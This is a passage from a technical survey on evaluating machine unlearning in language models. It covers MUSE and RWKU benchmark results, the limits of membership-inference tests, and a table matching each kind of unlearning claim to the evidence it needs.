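|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 24.4 | 0 |
| NPO with retain training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |

No single column is enough to judge a method. In the last row, the model has almost stopped reciting the articles, but it answers questions about them far better than the reference does. Its PrivLeak of 105.8 corresponds to an AUC of about .97, so the forget set is as easy to pick out as it was before unlearning, but now because the model predicts it unusually badly. Gradient ascent comes closest to the reference on PrivLeak, presumably because it ruined the model's predictions for every article alike.

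Lee and colleagues write that an unlearned model should match the retrained one on any measure. But for reciting text and answering questions, they treat lower scores as better, even when they fall below the retrained model's. Yoon and colleagues criticize this inconsistency. MUSE works as a test of deletion if one ignores the arrows showing which direction is better and measures how far each score is from the retrained model's.

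RWKU can't be repaired this way. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) targets 200 famous people and uses 13,131 questions and other prompts to test whether a model retains knowledge of them. A developer receives only a name and the model, with no forget set or retain set, because finding every training text that mentions a celebrity isn't feasible. To apply methods that need training text, Jin and colleagues first had the model write about the person. Another 11,379 prompts test neighbouring knowledge, which the model should keep. For example, after unlearning Stephen King, a model should be unable to name the author of *The Shining* but still able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

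RWKU has no retrained reference, so it measures how well a model's knowledge about a person is hidden. For example, telling an eight-billion-weight Llama model to act as if it had forgotten the person lowered its score on direct questions from 76.4 to 1.9, the best result of any method, without changing any weights. The instruction also lowered the score on neighbouring knowledge from 90.7 to 55.7, and it worked much less well on Phi-3, a smaller model. Refusal training cut the Llama model's score on direct questions to 13.4, but the model still scored 72.7 when filling in blanks in sentences about the person, compared with 85.9 before training. These findings are useful for claims about non-disclosure, especially because RWKU also tests nine kinds of adversarial prompt.

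### What a membership test can detect

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that membership inference suits deletion but not concept removal. A definition of memorization they use helps to explain why. For a training example x,

mem(x) = Pr[correct on x after training on D] − Pr[correct on x after training on D without x]

A picture of a cat labeled "chair" scores close to 1, since a model would be unlikely to predict that label unless it had trained on that picture. An ordinary picture of a cat scores close to 0. A membership test looks for this kind of effect, where training on an example changes the model's predictions for that same example. The test is relevant to deletion because deletion should remove that effect.

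A model's knowledge of a subject comes mainly from many examples other than the one being tested. A routine paragraph about viruses may affect the model so little that the membership test can't detect it, even though the model knows plenty of virology. The documents that developers use to represent a subject may not have been in the training data at all, and then there is no membership to detect.

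*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) tries to adapt the test by unlearning one set of claims and then checking whether related claims from a second set, which it calls semantic members, still look like training data. This can show whether forgetting spreads beyond the unlearned claims, but not whether the model has lost its knowledge of the subject, because a model can know a claim without having memorized any particular statement of it.

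Even for deletion, a membership score means little on its own. Researchers often take an AUC near .5 as a sign of forgetting. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, tested this assumption by retraining small models exactly. On a benchmark of scientific papers, the retrained models scored near .5. On a benchmark of books, retraining produced a score of .122, so the usual rule would have rejected a perfect deletion. The comparison texts seem to have been the problem. For one model, the retrained score rose from .257 to .523 when they were replaced with texts from the same pool that the model hadn't seen in fine-tuning.

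They then judged approximate methods on membership, on whether the change was specific to the deleted data, and on usefulness. In the one setting where they had validated the test with the retrained model, no version of gradient ascent with retain training, NPO with retain training or SCRUB met all three criteria.

Failing to detect membership doesn't prove its absence, since a stronger attack might succeed. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses a fairly strong attack that compares the treated model's probability for the right label with the average from four models trained without the forget set. It still warns that no collection of such attacks can certify that nothing leaks.

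### Matching the evidence to the claim

The table lists the minimum a paper should report for each objective. "Instruction" means telling the model in its prompt to decline or act ignorant.

| Objective | Reference model | Suitable tests | Minimum baseline | Claim the evidence can't support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Model retrained without the forget set, ideally several times | Distance to the reference on new wordings; membership inference; derived capabilities; recovery test on both models | Original model; NPO with retain training | The model can't give the answer |
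| Concept removal | Model trained without any text on the subject | New questions across the subject; neighbouring knowledge; recovery test on both models | Original model; RMU | Particular documents have no influence left |
| Refusal training | No retrained model needed; compare with the original | Answers to forbidden requests; refusals of harmless ones; follow-up questions | Instruction; "I don't know" training | The model lacks the knowledge |
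| Likelihood suppression | Original model; a model that never saw the text shows how much overlap to expect | Many continuations; paraphrases; the model as released, including any rounding of weights | Gradient difference; NPO with retain training; "I don't know" training; output filter | The knowledge has left the weights |
| Model editing | Model trained on the new fact | Paraphrases; similar subjects; consequences of the new fact | Fine-tuning on the new fact; stating it in the prompt | The old fact is gone |
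| Obfuscation | Original model, for everything outside the subject | Several question formats; false statements made to users; neighbouring knowledge | Instruction; RMU for hazardous subjects | Accuracy near chance means ignorance |
| Non-disclosure with an output filter | The same model without the filter | Forbidden content that gets through, including under adversarial prompts; harmless answers blocked | Search for names or exact text; instruction | Anything about the weights |

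A method that serves two objectives, such as concept removal followed by refusal training, needs the evidence from both rows. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* recommends recording the results of different kinds of test separately instead of combining them into one score. A combined score can hide a failure on the one test that matters for the claim.

A promise that covers people who hold the weights also needs a recovery test, whichever row it belongs to.

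### A paper that reports only zero overlap

Suppose a paper claims its method makes a model behave as if it had never trained on a set of news articles. Its only evidence is that the model's answers to questions about those articles share no words with the correct answers.

MUSE's figures show how little a score of zero establishes. On such questions, the retrained reference scored 33.1 and the original model 63.9. The original is therefore 30.8 points from the reference and a model that scores zero is 33.1 points away, so a treatment that lowers the score to zero moves the model slightly further from its stated target. On recitation, a zero would be an improvement, at 20.8 points from the reference instead of 37.6, but it would still be too low.

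The score also doesn't show what the model does instead. It could be declining politely, repeating one word or answering in another language. In MUSE, both methods that reached zero on these questions also scored zero on the articles they were supposed to keep. The paper's evidence shows only that the model didn't reproduce the expected words when the researchers asked these questions in this way.

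For this to support a claim of suppression, the researchers would have to add paraphrased questions, scores on other articles and the baselines in the table, because a prompt instruction or an output filter might achieve the same result with much less effort. For a claim of deletion, they would need the retrained reference and should report how far each score is above or below the reference's.
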